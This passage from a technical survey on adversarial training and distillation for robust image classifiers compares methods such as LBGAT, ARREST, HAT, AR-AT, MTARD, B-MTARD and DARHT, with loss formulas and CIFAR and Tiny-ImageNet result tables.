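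Teacher and student have the same architecture, so a capacity gap can't explain this result. The last checkpoint has probably become confident on the unlearnable images by memorising them, whereas the bad teacher in the theory gets its confidence from a feature that the student cannot represent. In both cases, the student receives confident labels for images that it can fit only by memorising. The same explanation may apply to the ResNet-18 teacher from RobustBench that produced weak students, though Lee and Chung don't test this. The result also suggests that a network can teach itself if its labels come from a copy that hasn't overfitted, such as an average of its earlier weights.

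### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

These findings imply that the best robust teacher for a student is the one least certain about the images that the student can't learn. Finding the exact set of unlearnable images takes 60 networks, but Lee and Chung approximate it with one. They train a network with PGD-AT, take it at its peak performance and collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack. They then give each candidate teacher the attacked versions of these images and average the entropy of its outputs.

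Across 19 public teachers for CIFAR-10, the correlation between this average and the student's final robust accuracy was above 0.9. It was also above 0.9 when a TRADES network selected the images. The teacher's own AA accuracy did not predict the student's.

The rule also fits the results at smaller attack limits. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students when training and testing use the same limit. With ten classes, the highest possible entropy is 2.30.

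| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student, 2/255 (%) | Student, 4/255 (%) | Student, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1.906 | 80.18 | 72.03 | 55.47 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1.582 | 81.42 | 71.13 | 53.48 |
| WRN-94-16 | 0.872 | 79.89 | 66.70 | 44.39 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.198 | 79.46 | 65.47 | 41.85 |

The students are within two points of each other at 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, but almost 14 points apart at 8/255. Their order at 8/255 matches the order of their teachers' entropy.

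High entropy alone is not enough, because a teacher that gives every class the same probability has the highest possible entropy but provides no information. Lee and Chung avoided this problem by using the rule to rank only teachers more robust than the student could become through PGD-AT or TRADES.

Early stopping would remove some of the difference between teachers. Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher (entropy 0.059) with an uncertain one (entropy 1.882), using five distillation methods. At the end of training, the students' accuracy under PGD averaged 42.5% with the confident teacher and 55.0% with the uncertain one. But the confident teacher's students had fallen 7.2 points from their peak, and the uncertain teacher's students only 0.5. Their peaks were therefore about 49.7% and 55.5%, so keeping the best checkpoint would shrink the gap from 12.5 points to just under six.

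## Training beside a clean network, and doing without it

An ordinary classifier has no robustness, but it classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, many more than a robust network of the same size does. Three methods try to pass some of that clean accuracy on to a robust network. LBGAT trains an ordinary network alongside the robust one, ARREST keeps the robust network's internal features close to those of a fixed ordinary network, and HAT uses an ordinary network to label extra training images.

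Zi and colleagues found with RSLAD that simply using an ordinary network as the teacher makes the student lose too much robustness. LBGAT, ARREST and HAT lose far less, but the benefit may not come from the second network itself. Waseda and colleagues argue that the second network mainly helps avoid two problems that arise when clean and attacked images share all of a network's layers, and that a single network can avoid them too.

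### LBGAT trains both networks together

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, first trained a robust network to reproduce the logits of a fixed ordinary one. The ordinary network receives the clean image and the robust network receives the attacked version. In the learnable version, LBGAT, both networks start from random weights and train together. With $r$ for the robust network's logits and $n$ for the clean network's, the loss is

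$$L_{\text{LBGAT}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(r(x'), n(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(n(x), y\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits. Only the clean network's classification loss contains the true label. Adding a cross-entropy loss for the robust network lowered its accuracy under PGD by two points.

The MSE term updates both networks. Suppose there are two classes, and the clean network gives a cat picture logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, while the robust network gives the attacked picture 2 and 3. The MSE term pushes the robust network's cat logit up and the clean network's cat logit down, each with a strength of 3. The true label pushes the clean network's cat logit back up with a strength of only 0.02, because that network is already confident. The clean network therefore becomes less confident on images that the robust network can't yet classify under attack.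 Lee and Chung later found that good robust teachers are also uncertain about images their students can't learn, which may help explain why the joint training works.

Joint training gave more robustness but less clean accuracy than a fixed guide. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-10 with a fixed guide reached 89.00% clean accuracy and 55.40% under PGD. With joint training it reached 87.08% and 56.60%, and with PGD-AT 86.82% and 52.87%. The fixed guide was an ensemble of two large networks and the jointly trained one was a ResNet-18, so the guides differed in size and number of networks as well as in how they were trained. The joint training result does show that a clean network can guide a much larger robust network.

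The table gives Cui and colleagues' main results for WRN-34-10, with clean accuracy first and AA accuracy second. The method in the last row adds the TRADES term, which matches the robust network's own outputs on clean and attacked inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 88.64 / 48.11 | 62.37 / 22.24 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.92 / 52.64 | 56.50 / 26.87 |
| LBGAT | 88.22 / 52.86 | 70.03 / 27.05 |
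| LBGAT with the TRADES term, $\beta=6$ | 81.98 / 53.14 | 60.43 / 29.34 |

LBGAT is about as robust as TRADES at $\beta=6$, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. Reducing $\beta$ in TRADES closes the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 but lowers AA accuracy by 4.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it closes less than half of the gap.

### ARREST fine-tunes a clean network

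ARREST, from Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, trains an ordinary network for 100 epochs and then fine-tunes a copy of it on PGD examples for 20. The original stays frozen and guides the copy's features, which are the values it computes just before the final pooling and classification:

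$$L_{\text{ARREST}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x'), h_0(x)\big), \qquad d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ gives the copy's features, $h_0$ gives the frozen original's features, and $\lambda$ is 50. The distance $d$ depends only on the angle between the two feature vectors.

During the first ten epochs of fine-tuning, ARREST also measures the angle between the copy's features for each clean image and the original network's. If the angle exceeds a threshold, usually 30°, ARREST replaces the adversarial example with the clean image plus random noise within the same limit, which Suzuki and colleagues call noisy replay. Using the clean image without noise kept clean accuracy high, but the network gained no robustness during fine-tuning.

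They tested the parts of ARREST separately on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AA accuracy.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT from random weights | 84.71 / 44.19 | 87.14 / 44.04 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 84.08 / 45.36 | 87.54 / 48.74 |
| Fine-tuning with feature matching | 85.11 / 46.01 | 88.52 / 50.20 |
| Fine-tuning with noisy replay | 85.52 / 45.29 | 88.94 / 48.63 |
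| ARREST (all three) | 86.63 / 46.14 | 90.24 / 50.20 |

On the WRN-34-10, fine-tuning alone, which doesn't need the frozen network, accounts for 4.7 of the 6.2 points of AA accuracy that ARREST gains over PGD-AT. The frozen network contributes most of the gain in clean accuracy and keeps the features closer to the originals. The cosine similarity between the robust and ordinary networks' features on clean images was 0.26 for PGD-AT, 0.75 for fine-tuning alone and 0.90 for ARREST.

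The PGD-AT baseline here is weak, with AA accuracy more than eight points below that of Wu and colleagues' best checkpoint on the same architecture. Part of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from the short fine-tuning, which leaves less time for robust overfitting. Compared with Wu and colleagues' checkpoint, ARREST has 4.2 points higher clean accuracy and 2.4 points lower AA accuracy. This is still a better trade-off than lowering $\beta$ in TRADES usually gives.

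On CIFAR-100, ARREST reached 73.05% clean and 24.32% AA accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues list LBGAT at 70.25% and 26.73%, so neither method is better on both measures. On CIFAR-10, clean and AA accuracy add up to almost the same total for both methods, 140.44 for ARREST and 140.40 for LBGAT.

Matching features instead of logits seems to help within ARREST. When Suzuki and colleagues replaced the feature term with a logit term and left out noisy replay, the WRN-34-10 reached 87.45% clean and 49.62% AA accuracy, compared with 88.52% and 50.20% for features. *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training* (2022) had already argued for matching a clean network's features, on the grounds that a robust network can't easily learn them from logits alone.

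### HAT labels images beyond the attack limit

An image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training makes this margin larger than necessary in some adversarial directions, which harms clean accuracy. Their method, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds a third term to the TRADES loss to limit the margin. As Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write it, the loss is

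$$L_{\text{HAT}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+2\delta),\hat y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change found by the attack on the robust network, and $\hat y$ is the class that a fixed ordinary network predicts for $x+\delta$. The helper example $x+2\delta$ goes up to twice as far from the clean image as the attacker may go.

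Suppose the attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, but the ordinary network labels it "dog". HAT trains the robust network to label $x$ "cat", to give a similar output at $x+\delta$, and to label $x+2\delta$ "dog". The decision boundary therefore has to lie between $x+\delta$ and $x+2\delta$. The label "dog" is usually wrong for the helper example, $x+2\delta$. But when the attack has used the full limit, the helper example is outside that limit, so its label doesn't directly contradict the robustness target.

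*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT without extra data at 84.90% clean and 49.08% AA accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 86.12% and 51.75% for WRN-34-10. Yang, Kong and Kim compared HAT with TRADES on WRN-34-10, averaging three runs of each. On CIFAR-10, HAT had 86.98% clean and 54.63% AA accuracy, and TRADES had 85.86% and 54.31%. On CIFAR-100, HAT's clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower than TRADES's, and its AA accuracy was only 0.35 points higher. In these runs, the helper network brought a small gain on CIFAR-10 and no clear gain on the harder CIFAR-100.

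Their TRADES network reached 62.23% clean and 29.07% AA accuracy on CIFAR-100, far above the 56.50% and 26.87% for TRADES in Cui and colleagues' comparison. Against this stronger baseline, LBGAT's large lead in clean accuracy shrinks to 7.8 points, and its AA accuracy is two points lower.

### Gradient conflict

To find out why a separate network might supply a better target than the network's own clean output, which TRADES uses, Waseda and colleagues started with a single network and a simple loss:

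$$L_0 = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \gamma\,d(z',z)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the network's features for the clean and attacked images, and $d$ is their cosine distance. The last term is an invariance loss because it penalizes changes in the features under attack.

Waseda and colleagues found that in this loss, as in TRADES, the classification and invariance terms push many of the same weights in opposing directions. They call this gradient conflict and define it as a negative dot product between the two gradients. It affected more than 40% of a ResNet-18's parameters.

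Suppose one feature helps the network recognise cats, and has a value of 1.0 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one. The invariance loss pushes the 0.4 up, which repairs the damage done by the attack. It also pushes the 1.0 down, which makes the clean image harder to classify. A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, removes the second push by treating the clean features as a constant:

$$d(z',z) \;\longrightarrow\; d\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)$$

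When Waseda and colleagues trained with only the push on the clean features, the gradients conflicted strongly, but the conflict largely disappeared with only the push on the attacked features. This alone did not produce a better network: on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients rose from 0.06 to 0.68, while the ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and its AA accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%.

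### The mixture distribution problem

The other difficulty comes from batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks use to keep their internal values on a steady scale. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts each channel's batch mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of the mean and variance to use after training.

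Attacked images produce different internal values from clean ones. If a channel averages 1.0 on clean images and 1.6 on attacked ones, the running average for a mixture of the two may settle near 1.3, which matches neither. Waseda and colleagues call this the mixture distribution problem. A stop-gradient makes the problem worse because the clean features no longer move towards the attacked ones, so the difference between them grows.

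Waseda and colleagues address this by giving the network two sets of normalisation layers during training, one for clean images and one for attacked images, while sharing all other weights. Earlier methods also used separate layers, but required knowing at test time whether an image was clean or attacked. The new method avoids this by using the attacked-image layers for every image after training.

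The table shows the effect of each change to the simple loss, with clean accuracy first and AA accuracy second.

| Change | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93 / 46.50 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.70 / 20.72 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 / 45.21 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 61.82 / 19.76 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 / 47.96 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 62.72 / 24.32 |
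| Both | 85.51 / 49.30 | 88.27 / 47.98 | 67.04 / 22.25 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

Separate normalisation accounts for most of the gain in robustness, raising AA accuracy by 1.5 to 6.1 points. Adding the stop-gradient mainly improves clean accuracy, by about one point on CIFAR-10 and about five on CIFAR-100. Gradient conflict predicts accuracy poorly. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the version with the least conflict had the lowest clean and AA accuracy.

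### Asymmetric TRADES

Waseda and colleagues then applied the same two changes to TRADES. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss for this asymmetric TRADES is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(\tilde f(x),y\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\tilde f(x))\big)$$

where $\tilde f$ is the same network with the clean normalisation layers. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including the full method, AR-AT.

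| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | AA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Asymmetric TRADES | 85.62 | 48.58 |
| Asymmetric TRADES without stop-gradient | 82.13 | 48.97 |
| Asymmetric TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90 | 49.93 |
| LBGAT | 85.50 | 49.26 |
| AR-AT | 87.82 | 49.02 |

Asymmetric TRADES gains 4.4 points of clean accuracy over TRADES with no loss of robustness, and nearly matches LBGAT. LBGAT's lead of 0.7 points in AA accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance because its results vary between runs. Over five runs, LBGAT averaged 85.00% clean and 48.85% AA accuracy, with a standard deviation of almost half a point on each.

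Asymmetric TRADES also adds a classification loss on attacked images and reverses the direction of the KL divergence. These two differences from TRADES can't explain the gain by themselves, because removing either the stop-gradient or the separate normalisation brings clean accuracy back close to that of TRADES. However, the stop-gradient and separate normalisation do not add robustness here, as the version without separate normalisation has the highest AA accuracy in the table.

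### The full method, AR-AT

Asymmetric Representation-regularized Adversarial Training (AR-AT) matches features at several layers instead of matching the final outputs:

$$L_{\text{AR-AT}} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tilde f(x),y\big) + \frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} d\big(p_l(z'_l),\,\mathrm{sg}(\tilde z_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of matched layers, $z'_l$ and $\tilde z_l$ are the attacked and clean features at layer $l$, and $p_l$, the predictor, is a small two-layer network that estimates the clean features from the attacked ones. Because the attack changes at every step, the attacked features fluctuate, and the predictor can absorb some of this variation so that the classifier's own weights change more smoothly. In a test on ResNet-18 with one matched layer, adding the predictor raised clean accuracy from 85.51% to 86.29% and PGD accuracy from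 51.46% to 52.40%.

AR-AT weights the classification loss on attacked images by $\alpha$, the clean branch's training accuracy in the previous epoch, and the loss on clean images by $\beta = 1-\alpha$. If that accuracy is 80%, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Training therefore concentrates more on attacked images as accuracy on clean ones rises. Matching all the activation outputs in the network's last stage, instead of only the final features, raised clean accuracy by another 1.7 points on ResNet-18 and 1.9 on WRN-34-10, with little effect on accuracy under PGD.

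AR-AT still partly relies on a clean network, which shares all its weights with the robust one except those in the normalisation layers. The clean normalisation layers hold less than a thousandth of a ResNet-18's weights, but when Waseda and colleagues used them at test time, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84% and accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. The same convolutional weights are thus used in both a robust classifier and an almost undefended one. During training, the undefended classifier guides the robust one, much as in LBGAT, which uses separate weights, but AR-AT takes only 15% longer to train than PGD-AT.

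### Varying how many layers the branches share

To test whether separate networks help by avoiding these two problems, Waseda and colleagues varied how many weights the clean and attacked branches shared. In some versions the branches were completely separate networks, and in others they shared weights up to a chosen depth. In the version with the most sharing, they shared everything except any normalisation layers that the method keeps separate.

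The simple invariance loss and AR-AT without separate normalisation had difficulty reaching high robustness when the branches shared weights, and did better with separate networks. Full AR-AT performed well at every depth, and did better with shared layers than with separate networks.

This fits their explanation. With separate networks, the robust network's weights receive no gradient through the clean branch, just as if a stop-gradient were applied. Each network also has its own normalisation statistics. LBGAT has both properties, and ARREST largely has them because its guide is frozen and the copy trains only on attacked or noisy images. LBGAT's matching loss still pulls the clean network towards the robust network's outputs on attacked images, but the clean network is discarded after training.

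In 2020, Cui and colleagues had already tried a version of LBGAT that shared convolutional weights but kept normalisation separate. On CIFAR-100, sharing the weights lowered clean accuracy from 70.03% to 64.89% and AA accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%. This version had no stop-gradient, which could account for the lost clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues' single WRN-34-10 gained 5.1 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 when they added a stop-gradient to separate normalisation, but its AA accuracy barely changed. The missing stop-gradient therefore probably doesn't explain the three points of AA accuracy that Cui and colleagues lost by sharing weights.

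### Where the second network still leads

The results for larger networks support a more limited conclusion than the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10. In the table, the figures for LBGAT and both versions of AR-AT are averages over five runs, and the ARREST figures come from Suzuki and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AA accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
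|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT | 85.00 / 48.85 | 88.19 / 52.56 | 65.87 / 23.19 | 68.17 / 26.92 |
| ARREST | 86.63 / 46.14 | 90.24 / 50.20 | not reported | 73.05 / 24.32 |
| AR-AT | 87.82 / 49.02 | 90.89 / 50.77 | 67.51 / 23.38 | 72.51 / 24.18 |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44 / 50.28 | 90.06 / 54.03 | 67.17 / 24.36 | 72.37 / 27.31 |

With ResNet-18, AR-AT has higher clean accuracy than LBGAT and about the same robustness. With WRN-34-10, AR-AT again has higher clean accuracy, but LBGAT is more robust by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. ARREST is slightly ahead of AR-AT on CIFAR-100 in both clean accuracy and robustness, but the differences are about as large as the variation between AR-AT's runs.

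With weight averaging, AR-AT has higher clean and AA accuracy than LBGAT in every column. The comparison favours AR-AT because LBGAT and ARREST did not use averaging, which might have helped them too. Averaging also adds another set of weights.

A better test on CIFAR-10 changes only the attack limit used in training. When trained at 9/255 instead of 8/255 and tested at the usual limit, AR-AT's WRN-34-10 reached 89.83% clean and 52.60% AA accuracy, compared with 88.28% and 52.49% for LBGAT. LBGAT's lead in robustness therefore seems to reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10. Waseda and colleagues report no such test for CIFAR-100, where the evidence for a second network is strongest.

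In that comparison, LBGAT also gained little over a well-tuned single network on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was half a point higher than that of TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation trained at 5/255, and its robustness was almost the same. AR-AT trained at 9/255 beat that TRADES network by two points in clean accuracy.

On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, AR-AT reached 88.66% clean and 59.28% AA accuracy, while LBGAT reached 80.80% and 50.42%. This gap is weak evidence about whether a second network is needed, because LBGAT's training was unstable at its usual learning rate and Waseda and colleagues had to lower it. MART had the highest AA accuracy, 59.89%, but its clean accuracy was 4.6 points lower than AR-AT's.

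All these results come from convolutional networks with batch normalisation. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which normalises each input separately and keeps no running averages, so it would not mix clean and attacked statistics in the same way. A stop-gradient might then be enough, but Waseda and colleagues did not test this and leave open whether separate normalisation layers would help. The losses of LBGAT, ARREST and HAT do not depend on batch normalisation, so researchers could apply them to transformers unchanged.

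## Learning from a clean teacher and a robust teacher together

A student that copies a robust teacher rarely becomes much more accurate on clean images than the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES WRN-34-10 that Zi and colleagues used has 84.91% clean accuracy, and its RSLAD student reached 83.38%. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifies 93.18% of the clean images correctly but none under PGD. The gap in clean accuracy is wider on CIFAR-100, where a robust WRN-70-16 has 60.96% and an ordinary WRN-22-6 has 76.65%. Neither kind of network does well on both clean and attacked images, so several methods distil from one of each, unlike LBGAT, ARREST and HAT, which use an ordinary network without a robust teacher.

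### MTARD gives each teacher its own images

Zhao, Yu and colleagues, in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, introduced the best-known version, MTARD, in 2022. The clean teacher $T_{\text{nat}}$ labels the clean image, and the robust teacher $T_{\text{adv}}$ labels the attacked one:

$$L_{\text{MTARD}} = w_{\text{nat}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{nat}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + w_{\text{adv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{adv}}(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big), \qquad w_{\text{nat}} + w_{\text{adv}} = 1$$

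The attack is ten-step PGD against the student, using the true label, as in ARD. The robust teacher receives the attacked image, as in AdaAD, and both teachers stay fixed.

The two targets can conflict. Suppose the clean teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 on a clean picture and the robust teacher gives it 0.60 on the attacked version. A student that matched both would have to lower its probability by 0.38 in response to a change within the attacker's limit. RSLAD would instead train the student to match the robust teacher's clean output, say 0.80, on both images. MTARD's student therefore has to react more strongly to small changes than RSLAD's, and the weights $w_{\text{nat}}$ and $w_{\text{adv}}$ determine which target it misses by more.

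### Keeping the two learning speeds level

With fixed weights, one teacher can dominate and the student may learn little from the other. MTARD therefore adjusts the weights during training. It records both losses at the first step and afterwards tracks how much of each remains:

$$\tilde L_i(t) = \frac{L_i(t)}{L_i(0)}, \qquad r_{\text{adv}}(t) = \frac{\tilde L_{\text{adv}}(t)}{\tilde L_{\text{nat}}(t) + \tilde L_{\text{adv}}(t)}$$

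$$w_{\text{adv}}(t) = 0.025\, r_{\text{adv}}(t) + 0.975\, w_{\text{adv}}(t-1)$$

Suppose the clean loss has fallen from 2.0 to 0.4, leaving 20% of it, and the attacked loss from 1.5 to 0.9, leaving 60%. Then $r_{\text{adv}}$ is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. If the weight on the robust teacher was 0.5, it rises to 0.506 at this step and would reach 0.73 after a hundred steps if the losses stayed the same. The student is learning more slowly from the robust teacher, so that teacher's weight rises until the two losses shrink at similar rates.

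Learning from both teachers at equal speed is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't guarantee a good trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Single-teacher methods often weight attacked images much more heavily than clean ones. RSLAD, for instance, works best with a ratio of five to one. MTARD's rule reaches that ratio only if the remaining fraction of the attacked loss is five times that of the clean loss.

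### B-MTARD brings the teachers to similar entropy

An ordinary network is usually far more confident than a robust one, so its labels are nearly the same as the true labels. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, extended MTARD to B-MTARD, which also gives each teacher its own adjustable softmax temperature. With $H$ for entropy, the updates are

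$$\tau_{\text{nat}} \leftarrow \tau_{\text{nat}} - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H(T_{\text{nat}}(x)) - H(S(x))\big)$$

$$\tau_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow \tau_{\text{adv}} - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H(T_{\text{adv}}(x')) - H(S(x'))\big)$$

If a teacher's output is less spread out than the student's on the same image, the temperature rises and softens the teacher's labels; if it is more spread out, the temperature falls. The two teachers end up with equal entropy only if the student is equally uncertain on clean and attacked images.

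Take three classes, cat, dog and truck. The clean teacher produces logits of 9, 3 and 0 for a picture of a cat, and the robust teacher produces 2, 1 and 0 for the attacked picture. Suppose the student's entropy is 0.52 on both. The updates then move the teachers as follows:

| Teacher | Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, before | 1 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
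| Clean, after | 3 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.52 |
| Robust, before | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Robust, after | 0.57 | 0.831 | 0.144 | 0.025 | 0.52 |

The clean teacher's label is now softer, and the robust teacher's is sharper. At 0.001 per update, the clean teacher's temperature takes 2,000 updates to rise from 1 to 3. Each teacher uses one temperature for all images, so the entropies can match only on average.

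Sharpening the robust teacher's labels with a lower temperature risks overfitting, because it also makes the labels more confident on images the student can't learn robustly. Lee and Chung found that confident labels on such images cause overfitting.

### What W-Robust rewards

Zhao and colleagues judged MTARD mainly by weighted robust accuracy, or W-Robust, the plain average of clean and robust accuracy:

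$$\text{W-Robust} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{robust}}\big)$$

The experiments tested MTARD against PGD, CW (a logit-based attack), FGSM (which takes a single step of the full allowed size), Square Attack, and adversarial examples transferred from other networks. The largest gains in W-Robust came under Square Attack with a MobileNet-V2 student, where MTARD beat the best earlier method by 6.87 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.12 on CIFAR-100.

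*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack figures. The table gives the paper's results for a ResNet-18 variant, with W-Robust computed from those results under PGD and then under AutoAttack. At least one baseline probably comes from an earlier paper, since RSLAD's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 exactly matches the figure Zi and colleagues reported.

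| Method | CIFAR-10: clean / PGD / AA | W-Robust: PGD / AA | CIFAR-100: clean / PGD / AA | W-Robust: PGD / AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.40 / 51.47 / 47.76 | 67.4 / 65.6 | 56.21 / 31.34 / 25.48 | 43.8 / 40.8 |
| TRADES | 83.51 / 53.33 / 49.75 | 68.4 / 66.6 | 57.37 / 30.37 / 24.94 | 43.9 / 41.2 |
| ARD | 84.02 / 52.90 / 50.28 | 68.5 / 67.2 | 59.08 / 32.82 / 27.26 | 46.0 / 43.2 |
| RSLAD | 83.40 / 54.69 / 51.49 | 69.0 / 67.4 | 58.05 / 33.62 / 28.39 | 45.8 / 43.2 |
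| B-MTARD | 89.52 / 50.91 / 45.12 | 70.2 / 67.3 | 65.25 / 28.94 / 23.06 | 47.1 / 44.2 |

B-MTARD has by far the highest clean accuracy, about six points above RSLAD on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. It also has the lowest AA accuracy in the table on both datasets, below even PGD-AT. This doesn't show in W-Robust, because a point of clean accuracy makes up for a lost point of robust accuracy.

B-MTARD's lead over RSLAD also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, its lead in W-Robust is 3.2 points under FGSM and 1.2 under PGD, and it disappears under AutoAttack. B-MTARD's robust accuracy falls by 5.8 points between PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 3.2 for RSLAD. Some of its advantage under the weaker attacks therefore comes from adversarial examples that those attacks fail to find.

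Takahashi and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$ for accuracies $a$ and $b$, which penalises an imbalance between them. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the harmonic mean is 60.0 for B-MTARD, 60.7 for PGD-AT and 63.7 for RSLAD. No single formula suits every use, since a user who expects few attacks may well prefer B-MTARD despite its lower score. Two methods with the same average can also be very different classifiers, so the separate accuracies are more informative than either average.

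However, B-MTARD does more than move along the TRADES trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It beats Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 with $\beta = 0.4$ by 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 9.4 points under PGD, which is probably too much for differences in training to explain.

### Teachers of different architectures

Adversarial examples transfer more easily between similar networks than between dissimilar ones. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (Deng, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines convolutional teachers with vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and process them together. If an attack on the student misleads only one teacher, the other can still supply a useful label.

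In their method, DARHT, the student has an extra set of outputs for each teacher, in which it tries to reproduce that teacher's logits. Its ordinary class output learns from the true label alone. Each training step uses either the clean or the attacked image, with equal probability, and gives it to the student and all the teachers. Teacher $j$'s matching loss gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\mathrm{CE}_j)}{\sum_k \exp(-\mathrm{CE}_k)}$$

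where $\mathrm{CE}_j$ is the teacher's own cross-entropy loss on that image. If two teachers have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The clean teacher's job in MTARD goes here to whichever teacher happens to be more accurate on the image.

Deng and colleagues varied the set of teachers for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. All the teachers were trained with friendly adversarial training, which uses milder attacks than PGD-AT. The robust accuracies were measured with Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, which shrinks its step size as it runs.

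| Teachers | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, Auto-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two WRN-70s | 63.6 | 20.1 |
| Two ViTs | 63.8 | 21.0 |
| One WRN-70 and one ViT | 65.4 | 22.9 |
| Two of each | 67.1 | 24.3 |

With two teachers, mixing architectures adds about two points or more of robust accuracy, and two further teachers add another 1.4 points. Adversarial examples that fooled the student also fooled the teachers less often in a mixed pair (39.6%) than in a pair of ResNet-164s (46.5%) or ViTs (49.8%). Mixing the teachers' training methods instead of their architectures helped much less, raising clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to 91.9% and PGD accuracy from 49.9% to 50.6%.

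None of these experiments includes a DARHT student with one teacher. The nearest comparison is with RSLAD, which is far more robust on CIFAR-100. The table also includes LAS-AT, an adversarial training method that uses no teachers and learns its attack settings.

| Method | CIFAR-100: clean / Auto-PGD | W-Robust | Tiny-ImageNet: clean / Auto-PGD | W-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 57.91 / 30.52 | 44.22 | 36.80 / 16.70 | 26.75 |
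| MTARD | 64.27 / 24.06 | 44.17 | 40.90 / 13.70 | 27.30 |
| LAS-AT | not reported | not reported | 44.86 / 21.96 | 33.41 |
| DARHT | 66.98 / 24.70 | 45.84 | 48.20 / 20.45 | 34.33 |

On CIFAR-100, DARHT's clean accuracy is nine points higher than RSLAD's, but its robust accuracy is almost six points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, DARHT beats RSLAD and MTARD on both measures, although Deng and colleagues had to reimplement those two methods and ran them with DARHT's settings. LAS-AT, which uses no teacher, is 1.5 points more robust than DARHT.

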